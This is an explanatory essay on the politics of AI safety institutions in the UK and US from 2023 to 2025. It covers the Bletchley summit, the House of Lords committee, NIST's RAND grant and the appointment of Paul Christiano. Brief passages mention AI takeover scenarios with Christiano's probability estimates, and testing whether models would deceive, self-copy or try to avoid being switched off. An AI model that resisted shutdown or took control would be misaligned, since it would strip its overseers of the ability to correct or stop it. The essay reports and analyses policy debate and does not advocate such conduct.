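In the GZERO Media video *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, Marietje Schaake, a Stanford policy fellow and former member of the European Parliament, recalled "a lot of discussion" before the summit about whether the government was leaning too far towards the effective altruism and existential risk camp. She said the programme in practice left plenty of room to discuss discrimination, threats to democracy and the power of companies, and that she had met a wide variety of people from civil society.

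She did notice one gap. Jobs "barely got mentioned" until Sunak interviewed Musk after the summit and Musk predicted that AI would eliminate a great many of them. Kate Bell of the TUC had complained that unions and wider civil society were denied proper representation. Employment is therefore the best example for the critics' argument that who attends affects what gets discussed.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that "doomer-ism" had dominated some of the discussions but by no means all. Meta had brought its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to make the optimistic case. Martin placed himself between the two sides and thought the summit was very well executed overall.

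According to Frank, delegates concluded that people could control current systems fairly easily and that these systems did not pose an existential risk. They also agreed to work out which decisions people should never hand over to AI. Someone convinced of imminent extinction would have wanted much stronger conclusions, which fits the disappointment that one such researcher had already expressed about the summit's plans.

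The best-known criticism of the agenda came from US Vice President Kamala Harris, whose government supported the summit. In a speech at the US embassy on the first day, she asked about an elderly person who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm: "is that not existential for him?" Frank thought she was politely making a point that many sceptics had made more angrily. The US was also using the occasion to announce its own safety institute, so Harris did not object to testing frontier models, but she wanted a wider definition of safety.

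### The Lords committee on balance

In *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the summit "a significant achievement" but concluded that the government's attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". The committee, chaired by Baroness Stowell, had heard 41 expert witnesses.

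Its evidence included a timeline of government decisions. In April 2023, the government gave the new taskforce the job of building national AI capability and encouraging businesses and public services to adopt safe models. Over the summer, ministers announced the summit, disbanded the AI Council and renamed the taskforce to emphasise the risks of frontier models. In September, they disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit. By November, the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, and the work on adoption and national capability had gone back to the department.

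Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that the government had moved into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". In its evidence, the Open Data Institute blamed large technology companies for the summit's narrow view of risk. But Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the work had remained balanced and only the rhetoric had changed.

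The committee and the unions both thought the government was too preoccupied with catastrophe, but they wanted very different remedies. The committee asked for better protection against discrimination and misuse of data, but mainly it wanted more support for business and universities, including computing power, skills and spin-out companies. Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI House of Lords report* quotes Stowell's warning against missing opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks" and losing out on "a potential AI goldrush". The letter to Sunak contains no similar warning.

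The committee also distinguished between catastrophic and existential risk. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in damage. It considered such an event unlikely within three years but would not rule it out, and it recommended mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models. It said relying on voluntary commitments from a few companies would be "naïve". This was a tougher line than the government had taken at Bletchley. The committee sided with the sceptics only on threats to human life worldwide, calling concern about existential risk "exaggerated" and saying that it must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities.

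### Capture and groupthink

The committee said it had encountered "mounting concern" about regulatory capture throughout its inquiry. It said capture could come from lobbying or from officials' dependence on a small pool of private-sector experts, and warned that groupthink could have a similar effect. It described groupthink as a dominant view that nobody challenges systematically, and cited parliamentary work on the lessons of the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war.

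Some of the witnesses who warned of capture had commercial interests. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, cautioned against a "government-protected cartel" that would use speculative claims about risk to shut out competitors. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, made much the same argument with very different aims. Rules that apply only to hypothetical future models offer little to venture capitalists who want less regulation or to unions that want more.

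Groupthink is the closer match to what critics feared from EA. The committee's proposed safeguards would work against either problem:

- red teaming, in which a group tries to find the flaws in a proposal before officials adopt it
- outside criticism of policy at an early stage
- technical training for officials
- consultation on proposed technical standards
- measuring the effect of new policies on competition

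It also urged the government to appoint ethicists and social scientists to advise the institute. When the committee asked Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, what the department was doing to prevent capture, he offered no new safeguards and talked about removing barriers for smaller companies.

The committee's recommendations on personal interests covered only money. It said there was "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the change in policy. It nevertheless wanted the department to publish more about how it handled conflicts of interest, and to confirm within six months of a senior appointment that the measures were complete. Publication took sixteen months in Hogarth's case.

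### The government's reply

Camrose had given much of the government's answer before the committee finished its work. He accepted that the "tone" had swung between innovation and risk, and hoped in future to "talk with equal emphasis about safety and innovation". He said the two advisory boards had been closed because the department needed to be more agile, and denied that it had lost interest in responsible innovation.

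Four days after the Lords published their conclusions, the government responded to the White Paper consultation. It kept its plan to rely on existing regulators but promised them £10 million to improve their AI skills. The UK Government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024), the formal reply to the committee, followed on 2 May. UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the inquiry's official page, records that Stowell wrote back to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, the same day and that Donelan answered two weeks later. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records the Lords' debate on the committee's findings that November, by which time Labour had won a general election and the ministers responsible had left office.

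### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The claim that attention to AI's existential risks distracts from its present risks was familiar well before the summit. In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper written in reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". It also cites a *Washington Post* article from the following week about elite universities that had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". Few of the people who made this claim offered evidence for it.

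In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject would differ. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were in the next ten years, and how serious they would be.

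The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability, adjusted for the number of tests, of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of AI to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
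| Capability of AI to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability of AI to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of AI to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability of AI to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability of AI to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
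| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. Seven of the ten rows concern immediate harm, and the ratings rose or barely moved in six of them. They should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

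The exception is the drop of 0.42 in how serious people thought immediate harms would be, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, but all the participants in that experiment were American. Only the second experiment included British participants, who made up half of its 3,000 people, so the failure to repeat the result is weaker evidence about Britain than it seems. Hoes said cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, went further and called the distraction claim untrue. It also noted that Hoes had referred to "sci-fi doom" when publicising the paper, so any bias on her part probably ran against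 the result.

The experiments measured what individuals said immediately after reading a few headlines. They can't show what a year of such headlines does, and participants recruited through an online panel may differ from the general public. A bigger problem in applying the result to Bletchley is that people filling in a survey can rate every risk highly, while a government has to choose where to assign its few AI specialists. Martin saw the dispute as one about "the balance of finite effort". He recalled that governments had once worried, in good faith, about a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and had given less attention to the software flaws behind everyday data theft.

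For a government, spending is a better test than opinion. The taskforce and institute had £100 million for 2023–24 and 2024–25, while the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's challenge on fairness in AI had £400,000. That comparison overstates the critics' case, because data protection and equality regulators have their own budgets, and the government had also announced £54 million for university research on secure and trustworthy AI. The institute's money would probably not have paid for work on bias or surveillance otherwise, since ministers had first intended it for national capability and the adoption of AI. On the committee's own timeline, the turn towards safety mainly displaced industrial policy, so the Lords had better grounds for complaint than the unions did.

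Later critics have focused less on limited attention and more on power. The AI Now Institute argued in its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, that the promise of AGI makes objections to the companies over wages, energy or monopoly look petty beside a technology that is supposedly about to change everything. Müller and Spielkamp at AlgorithmWatch make a similar complaint about warnings of extinction. A survey experiment can't test this version of the criticism either, since it concerns how companies and politicians justify decisions.

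Some campaigners who want tighter control of AI have concluded that warning about extinction is a poor way to win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and partly because the danger seems unconnected to their own lives. They found that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Their findings agree with the Zurich ratings and suggest that public demand did not put loss of control on the Bletchley agenda. Ministers were more likely responding to scientists, companies and their own advisers.

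## NIST, the RAND grant and the appointment of Paul Christiano, 2023 to 2024

Members of Congress complained about the US institute's grants before anyone complained publicly about its staff. On 14 December 2023, six weeks after the Biden administration announced the institute, three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They included the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. The members thought NIST was about to fund AI safety research by outside groups without an open competition. Politico soon identified one of the groups as RAND, a think tank with large grants from Open Philanthropy.

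### The letter about grants

According to Lucas's spokeswoman in Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST officials told committee staff on 2 November that the agency intended to make research grants to two outside groups. She said NIST had published no call for applications, and did not mention the plan at a public session about the institute on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December. The committee wrote to NIST three days later.

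The members asked NIST to brief their staff on how it would award grants and use the money, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). They worried that NIST might fund research that did nothing to reduce risks, used invalid tests or was hidden by corporate secrecy. *Lawmakers Push NIST for Transparency in AI Research Funding* (Riotta, 2023) reports that they also said NIST had explained how organisations could join the institute's consortium, a group of outside bodies that would contribute expertise, but that the process for grants "differs significantly" from what it had told them.

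The letter also criticized AI safety research in general. Extracts in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) describe findings in the field as "often self-referential" and lacking the quality that comes from answering expert critics. The members added that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions, and that developing good tests for successive generations of language models "could itself take years." They wanted NIST to hold safety researchers to the same standards as other federal grant recipients.

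None of those extracts mentions effective altruism, and the letter did not name the two groups. Politico got RAND's name from two anonymous people, an AI researcher and an AI policy specialist at a major technology company. Lucas's spokeswoman would neither confirm nor deny it. One clue was a footnote in the letter, which cited a recent RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. In January 2024, RAND published the results of a larger exercise, in which access to a language model made no statistically significant difference to how workable teams' attack plans were. An organisation trying to exaggerate the danger would have had little reason to publish that result.

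RAND's position still gave Congress good reason to ask questions. Senior RAND staff had contributed extensively to President Biden's executive order on AI, which gave NIST much of its new work, and RAND was now apparently in line for NIST money to help with it. That would look bad whoever else funded RAND, but RAND had also received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Politico counted its chief executive, Jason Matheny, and a senior scientist, Jeff Alstott, among effective altruists. The committee already knew Matheny, who had testified at its hearing in June (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2023).

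Politico's two sources said that members and staff of the committee disliked RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy and its growing interest in existential risk. The policy specialist complained that people who worry about existential risk had no benchmarks and that their work "does not meet measurement science". The specialist's employer would probably have faced tighter rules under the policies those people wanted, so the remark deserves some caution. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the UK taskforce had recruited that autumn, said on the record that Congress was beginning to notice "ideological and political perspectives wrapped up in scientific language". This is close to a charge of cultural capture, though she did not say whose perspectives she meant.

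### What became of the grant

NIST told Politico that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". It would not say whether its officials had told the committee about RAND on 2 November. Another NIST spokesperson, Jennifer Huergo, confirmed that the agency had received the letter and said it "will respond through the appropriate channels", according to *America's Big AI Safety Plan Faces a Budget Crunch*, a Wired article reposted by AIPressRoom. On 19 December, NIST asked the public for advice on testing AI systems, and it kept the consortium open to new applicants until mid-January, but neither step dealt with the grants.

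It is unclear whether RAND ever received the money. Chowdhury said in February that she knew nothing about NIST's plans for research grants, and in March VentureBeat was still calling it a potential grant. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1*, a later comment on NIST's draft guidance about the misuse of AI models, was funded by gifts from RAND's supporters, which doesn't settle the question. The best-supported account is that NIST planned to fund two groups, one of them probably RAND, without a competition, and said it was considering a competition after Congress objected.

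Other journalists stated the story more strongly as they repeated it. VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*, published in February 2024, reported that the lawmakers had said they were "particularly concerned" about RAND, although their letter had not named it. A month later, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* gave a higher figure for RAND's Open Philanthropy funding, $25 million, citing Politico.

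Half of the lawmakers who had signed the letter criticising NIST's grants also asked for more money for the institute that would award them. In February 2024, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte led a request for an extra $10 million to set it up, and Lofgren joined them, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). The institute badly needed the money. Chowdhury told VentureBeat that the executive order had given NIST an "unfunded mandate", while the British had $100 million. With new duties, tight deadlines and no extra money, NIST had an obvious reason to turn to groups that were already doing the research.

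### VentureBeat's report of a revolt

In early March 2024, on the day Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced up to $10 million for the institute, VentureBeat reported in the headline of its story about Christiano that NIST staff were in revolt. It made four main claims about events inside the agency, and the evidence for them varied.

| Claim | Source given |
|---|---|
| Staff members and scientists had threatened to resign | At least two unnamed people with "direct knowledge of the situation" |
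| Officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day | One of those people |
| The appointment came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo | None; "was said to" |
| NIST employees feared that his ties to EA and longtermism could compromise the institute | None |

VentureBeat did not say how many "staff members and scientists" had reportedly threatened to leave. It named none of them and mentioned no letter or petition. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had not answered its questions when the article appeared.

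Effective altruists discussing VentureBeat's story online quickly asked whether its anonymous sources worked at NIST. The article didn't say so, and one reader reasoned that a journalist with sources on the staff would normally mention it. Another replied that an employee might have asked VentureBeat to leave that out, in case NIST traced the leak. A third thought the story was more likely than not to be broadly correct, since a threat to resign is fairly concrete, but agreed that it would be misleading if only one or two people had made such a threat. These readers had their movement's reputation to protect, but their doubts are reasonable because they concern the article's wording, which anyone can check.

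Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists was the only person quoted by name about the staff's mood, and he did not confirm the threats to leave. He said he understood "the apprehension NIST scientists would be having", which describes how he expected them to feel, and that it would be a shame if an appointment drove out NIST's best scientists. He did not claim to have spoken to anyone who planned to leave.

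Later coverage added little to VentureBeat's report. The Daily Beast called the story a "mutiny" the following week, but cited only VentureBeat. It also stated as fact that Raimondo had fast-tracked Christiano. When the department confirmed the appointment in April, SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) did not mention any unrest at NIST. Neither outlet named anyone who had resigned. Elham Tabassi, the long-serving NIST scientist who had become the institute's chief technology officer in February, was still in her post.

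The lack of a known resignation is only weak evidence that nobody threatened to resign. People sometimes threaten to quit to stop an appointment, then stay when it goes ahead, and a scientist who does leave may not say why publicly. VentureBeat's report is decent evidence that some people at NIST were unhappy enough to talk about quitting. It doesn't show how many, and "revolt" implies a collective action that nobody has documented.

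### Objectivity and haste

Staff unhappy with the appointment reportedly feared that Christiano's association with EA and longtermism could damage the institute's "objectivity and integrity". VentureBeat gave no example of a decision he might distort, but some are easy to imagine. The head of a testing programme helps to choose what it tests, and someone who fears an AI takeover might spend the budget on deception and self-copying rather than on bias or ordinary security flaws. Someone with strong expectations might also interpret ambiguous test results to fit them.

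The usual protection against both problems is to publish the methods so that other laboratories can repeat the work. This is harder with frontier models, because testers may need to keep their questions about biological weapons secret and companies don't want outsiders to describe unreleased products. The House members had already complained that AI safety research groups "hide behind secrecy", and a government institute doing the same research would have some of the same reasons to be secretive.

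The institute cannot compel anyone to follow its guidance, so a reputation for having made up its mind about AI would hurt it even if Christiano behaved impeccably. In February, Chowdhury had told VentureBeat that she loved the institute's position inside NIST, whose staff she called "sort of the adults in the room" because they were career employees who did not owe their jobs to whoever was in power.

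If Raimondo did personally choose Christiano, she weakened the arrangement that Chowdhury admired. VentureBeat described the job as non-political, but career staff would naturally worry if a cabinet member chose the researcher for it. The April announcement said that Raimondo had "named" Christiano and four others. That is consistent with her having chosen him personally but doesn't prove it, because departments routinely announce appointments in the secretary's name.

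The complaint about haste is weaker. VentureBeat's source said that officials had hidden the appointment from colleagues, but the article didn't identify any step they had skipped. In December 2023, the federal personnel office had given agencies faster ways to hire AI specialists, so a quick appointment could have been proper. Kaushik wrote on X that hiring someone quickly "should be celebrated not frowned upon", because the executive order's deadlines required it. The order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to produce guidelines for developers of the most powerful models. The department announced Christiano's appointment 100 days before that deadline.

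Kaushik supported Christiano less strongly than some quotations suggest. He thought Christiano was a strong candidate for certain tasks, but that the institute should build on NIST's strengths rather than change the agency's purpose. If NIST lost its "superstar scientists" over the appointment, he hoped Raimondo would weigh the loss and reconsider. He held her responsible for ensuring that appointments stayed true to NIST's methods.

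### The April appointment

Raimondo announced the institute's new leaders on 17 April 2024, including Christiano as head of AI safety. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on "capabilities of national security concern", and advise on how to carry out such tests and how developers could make their models safer. The announcement did not mention extinction, loss of control or effective altruism.

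The department based its case for Christiano on his technical work. He had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer uses their preferences to train the model further. The method helped turn language models into usable assistants such as ChatGPT. The testing group he had started at ARC had since become a separate organisation, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR).

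His colleagues came from very different backgrounds.

| Person | Post at the institute | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | White House aide who worked on the executive order |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST scientist |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | AI alignment and model testing |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Anthropologist; ran research programmes for US defence and intelligence agencies |
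| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Lawyer; Commerce Department manager |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Political scientist at Stanford |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House AI office; earlier a NIST adviser |

Christiano was the only member of the team with a prominent link to EA. Reich, whose job was to make sure civil society groups had a say, has written critically about the power of large philanthropic foundations. Latonero had worked on NIST's own risk framework and advised the UN on human rights. The team was more varied than the British taskforce's external advisory board had been. But Christiano was in charge of testing frontier models, the institute's main technical job.

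Officials justified the appointments by praising the appointees. Raimondo said she had chosen individuals who were "the best in their fields". Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, said the government needed experts from civil society, technology and science. Locascio, NIST's director, said the appointees would help to "establish the measurement science" behind safe AI, which was probably the most she could say to reassure her own scientists. None of them mentioned the reported threats to resign.

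The department also did not say whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which British journalists had asked about in 2023. He had left the company too long ago for the one-year rule on former employers to apply, but a remaining stake would have barred him from matters affecting OpenAI's value unless he had a waiver. The question became relevant in August 2024, when NIST announced agreements under which the institute would test models from OpenAI and Anthropic and, working with its British counterpart, suggest safety improvements to both companies.

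### Were there other candidates?

Christiano's supporters could argue that very few people were able to do the job. The British taskforce's trouble recruiting supports that argument, and the US institute had even less money.

The job required skill in elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools, trying many prompts or training it further. If testers do this badly, a dangerous model can look harmless. In early 2024, most people who had done this work on the largest models were employed by the companies that built them. Among outside groups, the one Christiano had started was probably the best known, because it had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Raimondo could have hired someone directly from a leading company, but that person would probably have held recently acquired shares in it, and the institute wanted to test that company's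 models.

NIST scientists had studied machine learning and language processing for decades, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. They were used to measuring how accurately a system recognises a face or transcribes speech, where testers can compare its output with a known right answer. Testers have no such answer when they assess whether a chatbot would help an amateur build a weapon, or whether a model would try to avoid being switched off. The institute needed people who knew how to make a measurement reliable and people who knew what to look for in a frontier model. Tabassi had the first kind of expertise and Christiano the second.

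Kaushik's example, the executive order's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, is a poor one for the argument. Christiano's degrees are in mathematics and computer science, and the department's biography of him doesn't mention any work on weapons. One of the effective altruists discussing the article raised the same doubt. Testing whether a model could help with a biological weapon takes biologists to write the questions and mark the answers, as well as someone who can elicit the model's best attempt. Christiano was well qualified to elicit that attempt, and the government already employed people who could write the questions and mark the answers.

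It is also unclear whom else the department considered. University researchers had built widely used public tests of language models, and security firms had experts at breaking into software. Few of them had worked on models before release, but they could have learned, and some would have had neither an EA tie nor shares in a leading company. Experienced candidates were scarce enough that Christiano would have been on almost any shortlist, but that doesn't show he was the only possible choice.

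The shortage arose because EA funders had paid for this kind of research for years while governments mostly ignored it. A government could therefore hire the best available candidate and still end up with the funders' priorities.

NIST could easily have tested the argument that hardly anyone else could do the research by opening the RAND grant to competition. If the argument was right, RAND would have won, and NIST would have had a good answer for Congress. A competition would have taken some months, a real drawback for an agency with a July deadline, but the committee's members had said plainly that doing the work well mattered more to them than doing it quickly.

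### The chance of "doom"

Journalists mostly introduced Christiano to the public by citing his 50/50 estimate of the chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level. He gave that estimate in a 2023 interview on the podcast *Bankless*, which SiliconANGLE quoted. He had also put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at about 10 to 20%.

Reporters took different numbers from the same interview. Al-Sibai's headline, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, used the top of the lower range. The Daily Beast wrote in March 2024 that Christiano predicted a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity, and compared this to a coin flip. SiliconANGLE called him an "AI 'doomer'" in its headline and opened with the 50%, but quoted both of his statements further down.

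Shortly after the interview, Christiano had published a list of his estimates because he thought people were misinterpreting them. He distinguished between extinction and a bad future that people survive. He defined an AI takeover as a world governed by AI systems that don't share human values or care much about helping people, which need not involve any deaths. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

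| Outcome | His estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems that people build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build later does | 7% |
| An AI takeover of either kind | 22% |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most people die in that time for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Most people die in that time for any reason | 20% |
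| Humanity has ruined its future in that time, whether or not people survive | 46% |

Christiano put the chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future within 10 years of building powerful AI" at 46%, which is evidently what he had meant by a 50/50 chance of doom. The 46% is the sum of 22% for an AI takeover, 9% for mass death without one, and 15% for other disasters such as a permanent dystopia. The Daily Beast's number roughly matched this estimate, but its readers would have taken it as the chance that AI would take over and kill most people. Christiano put that chance at 11%, about a fifth as high, and the chance that most people would die, with or without a takeover, at 20%.

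Christiano described his estimates as best guesses that changed from day to day, and told readers to "treat these numbers as having 0.5 significant figures". He said that only the 15% chance that AI systems people build would take over had much to do with his work, and he didn't recommend that anyone defer even to that number. The estimates also assumed that people would try to prevent a disaster. If nobody tried to prevent a takeover, he thought the chance was more like 50%. Someone with that view would think safety work was extremely valuable, and would not think catastrophe was inevitable, which the label "doomer" tends to imply.

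Critics could fairly answer that the corrected numbers are still alarming. A 22% chance that AI systems end up governing the world is an extraordinary estimate for a government's head of AI safety to hold, and Christiano had no data to calculate it from. It was higher than Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI, although the two estimates covered different outcomes and periods. NIST scientists who distrusted forecasts of unprecedented events had good reason to distrust this one, as Christiano himself had more or less told them to do.

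People outside effective altruism made such guesses too. The Daily Beast reported that Lina Khan, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, had put hers at 15%, and that Schumer had asked the guests at a Senate forum for theirs. The job also did not depend on the estimate. If a model can give a novice working instructions for making a nerve agent, a competent tester will find that out whether he thinks the chance of a takeover is 22% or zero. Christiano's opinion would matter more when the institute was deciding which dangers to look for, but the department had already told him to concentrate on national security.

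## New governments, new names and a partisan charge, 2025 to early 2026

In 2023 complaints about effective altruists in government came mostly from campaigners, academics and journalists, many of whom distrusted large technology companies just as much. By late 2025 the loudest complaints came from the Trump administration and its allies, who thought EA money was behind the calls to regulate AI. By then a Labour government in London and a Republican one in Washington had renamed the two institutes, dropping the word "safety" from both names.

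### Republicans take up the argument

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas was already making the argument in 2024, when he wrote to several federal agencies to object that staff lent to the government by outside organisations were working on AI policy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he named Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, and claimed that "large AI technology companies are influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside".

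Critics on the left made a similar argument. The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that worries about existential risk had often drawn attention away from the harm companies were already doing. It thought philanthropists' and governments' interest in those worries had ended up tying governments more closely to the industry. It cited as evidence the two safety institutes' work on testing with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

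Cruz and AI Now described much the same channel of influence but wanted opposite responses to it. AI Now wanted binding rules to hold the companies to account, while Cruz suspected that the companies wanted rules in order to hamper their competitors. AI Now also objected that Republicans were using the complaint to target groups that had campaigned for legislation like SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. As an example, it cited an inquiry that Cruz opened into an AI non-profit in April 2025.

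By then many companies had turned against regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but by AI Now's account he was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. If talk of catastrophe had ever helped the companies, it helped them much less by the time Republicans began blaming them for it.

### The US institute's first months under Trump

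Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI soon after taking office in January 2025 but did not abolish the institute that NIST had set up to help carry it out. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February. In the LinkedIn post announcing her departure, she gave no reason and said she was confident that the institute's "future is bright" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). She had helped write the revoked order as an economic adviser to Biden (Whitford, 2025, *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*), so her departure was not very surprising. She later went to work for Anthropic.

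Two weeks later, the institute nearly lost most of its staff. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its semiconductor programme. The cuts were aimed at employees still on probation, which usually lasts a year. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, thought the cuts could end the institute.

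The institute survived, and by May Axios reported that it had narrowly avoided the worst. The rule would have removed staff whether or not they were effective altruists, so the episode is poor evidence that anyone was purging them for their beliefs. The institute's defenders mainly cited national security and competition with China. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Meyer that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the cuts "a gift to China".

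In March 2025, NIST sent new instructions to the outside scientists who worked with the institute, as Wired first reported (summarised in Smith 2025, *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*). NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected of members, and told them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The wording followed a January 2025 executive order that called for AI free of "ideological bias".

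Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* gave a stronger version, in which NIST told the scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. It would be harder for scientists to keep studying fairness if the word were removed from their project's aims than if it were removed only from a list of skills. Smith's version is closer to Wired's and is safer to rely on.

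Two of the three terms, "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", are used by researchers who study bias and discrimination, many of whom thought in 2023 that effective altruists were getting too much attention. "AI safety" is a broader term, but EA-funded researchers also use it for their own field, so both groups lost terms they used. The administration's later demands focused on the first group. Its AI plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework, according to Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI*. Trump said he was "getting rid of woke".

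Whitford (2025) reported in April, in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, that the president's directive on bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners, and that it raised questions about how Republican priorities might shape NIST's study of powerful AI systems. A year earlier, NIST staff had reportedly feared that one appointee's EA ties would damage the institute's objectivity.

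### Two renamings

Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's official account is *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the American institute's new name on 3 June in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

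| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given | The name should reflect work on serious risks with security implications | Officials had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations" |
| Dangers named | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, hidden flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI |
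| New work | A criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office | Assessing foreign AI systems; opposing "burdensome" regulation abroad |
| Left out | Bias and freedom of speech, by name | Bias, fairness and civil society, without comment |
| Effective altruism, existential risk or AGI | No mention | No mention |

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Yet the same press release ruled out a focus on bias. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* rightly called this a significant departure from the original mandate. In November 2023 the government had promised that the institute would explore everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI, and one of its demonstrations at Bletchley had been about bias.

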